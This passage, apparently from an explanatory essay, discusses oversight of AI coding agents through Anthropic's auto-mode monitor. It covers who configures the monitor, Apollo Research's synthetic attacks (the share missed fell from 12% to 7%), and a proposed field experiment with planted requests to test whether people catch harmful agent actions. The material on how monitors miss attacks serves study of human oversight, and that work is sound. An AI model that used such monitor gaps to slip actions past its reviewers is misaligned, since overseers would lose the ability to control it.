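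Someone has to decide beforehand what counts as agreement. Anthropic writes the monitor's fixed instructions for interpreting what a user has authorised. Users can change which destinations the monitor trusts, which actions it blocks and which exceptions it allows. A company's administrators can impose a mode on everyone or switch auto mode off. Users who never open the settings leave these choices to Anthropic, perhaps without knowing it.

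That isn't necessarily a loss of human control, since people who set a limit in advance can still control a machine months later. But the owner of the online shop could calculate the most the refund program could lose under a £300 limit, and nobody can calculate the maximum loss under an AI monitor. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to avoid interruptions. It reports that its business customers' programmers propose about 25% more code changes in auto mode.

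Outside tests can partly make up for this. The safety company Apollo Research tested the monitor with synthetic attacks, some of which Anthropic never saw. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Users would also need a readable record of what the monitor allowed, and someone to check a random sample of it, as with the shop's refunds.

### What a field experiment would have to measure

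An experiment in real workplaces could show whether any of these arrangements gives people a usable veto. Researchers could randomly assign developers working on their own projects to approve each action, to supervise an agent with automatic blocking, or to decide only the cases a monitor selects. The developers would agree to occasional planted requests without knowing when they would come. As in the tester study, approving one would have no effect. The requests would have to be rare, perhaps one a month, because people who expect a test pay more attention.

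Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish how attentive people feel, how they behave and whether they catch the problem, and the experiment would need to record all three. For each planted request, and for real mistakes that came to light later, the researchers would measure:

- how long the person had before the effect became irreversible, and how long they took to respond
- whether they stopped the action, and could explain what was wrong with it
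- how often they stopped harmless actions
- how much damage remained after they tried to undo a harmful one.

Researchers should plant the requests at random times, so that a falling detection rate could not simply reflect which developers worked the longest sessions. If people who review every request catch 15% of the planted ones and those who see only selected cases catch 30%, about 125 developers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The monitor would have to forward every planted request in this comparison, and the researchers would test separately how many it misses.

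The study would have to run for months to find out whether supervising agents erodes skill. Every so often, developers in each group would find and repair a fault without any AI, as would a comparison group who rarely used agents. If the supervisors' skills declined faster, that would be direct evidence for the third step of Mitchell and colleagues' argument. Testing the fourth step would require a different experiment. Researchers would train one agent on approvals from tired users and another on carefully checked approvals, then compare how easily fresh reviewers caught each agent's mistakes.
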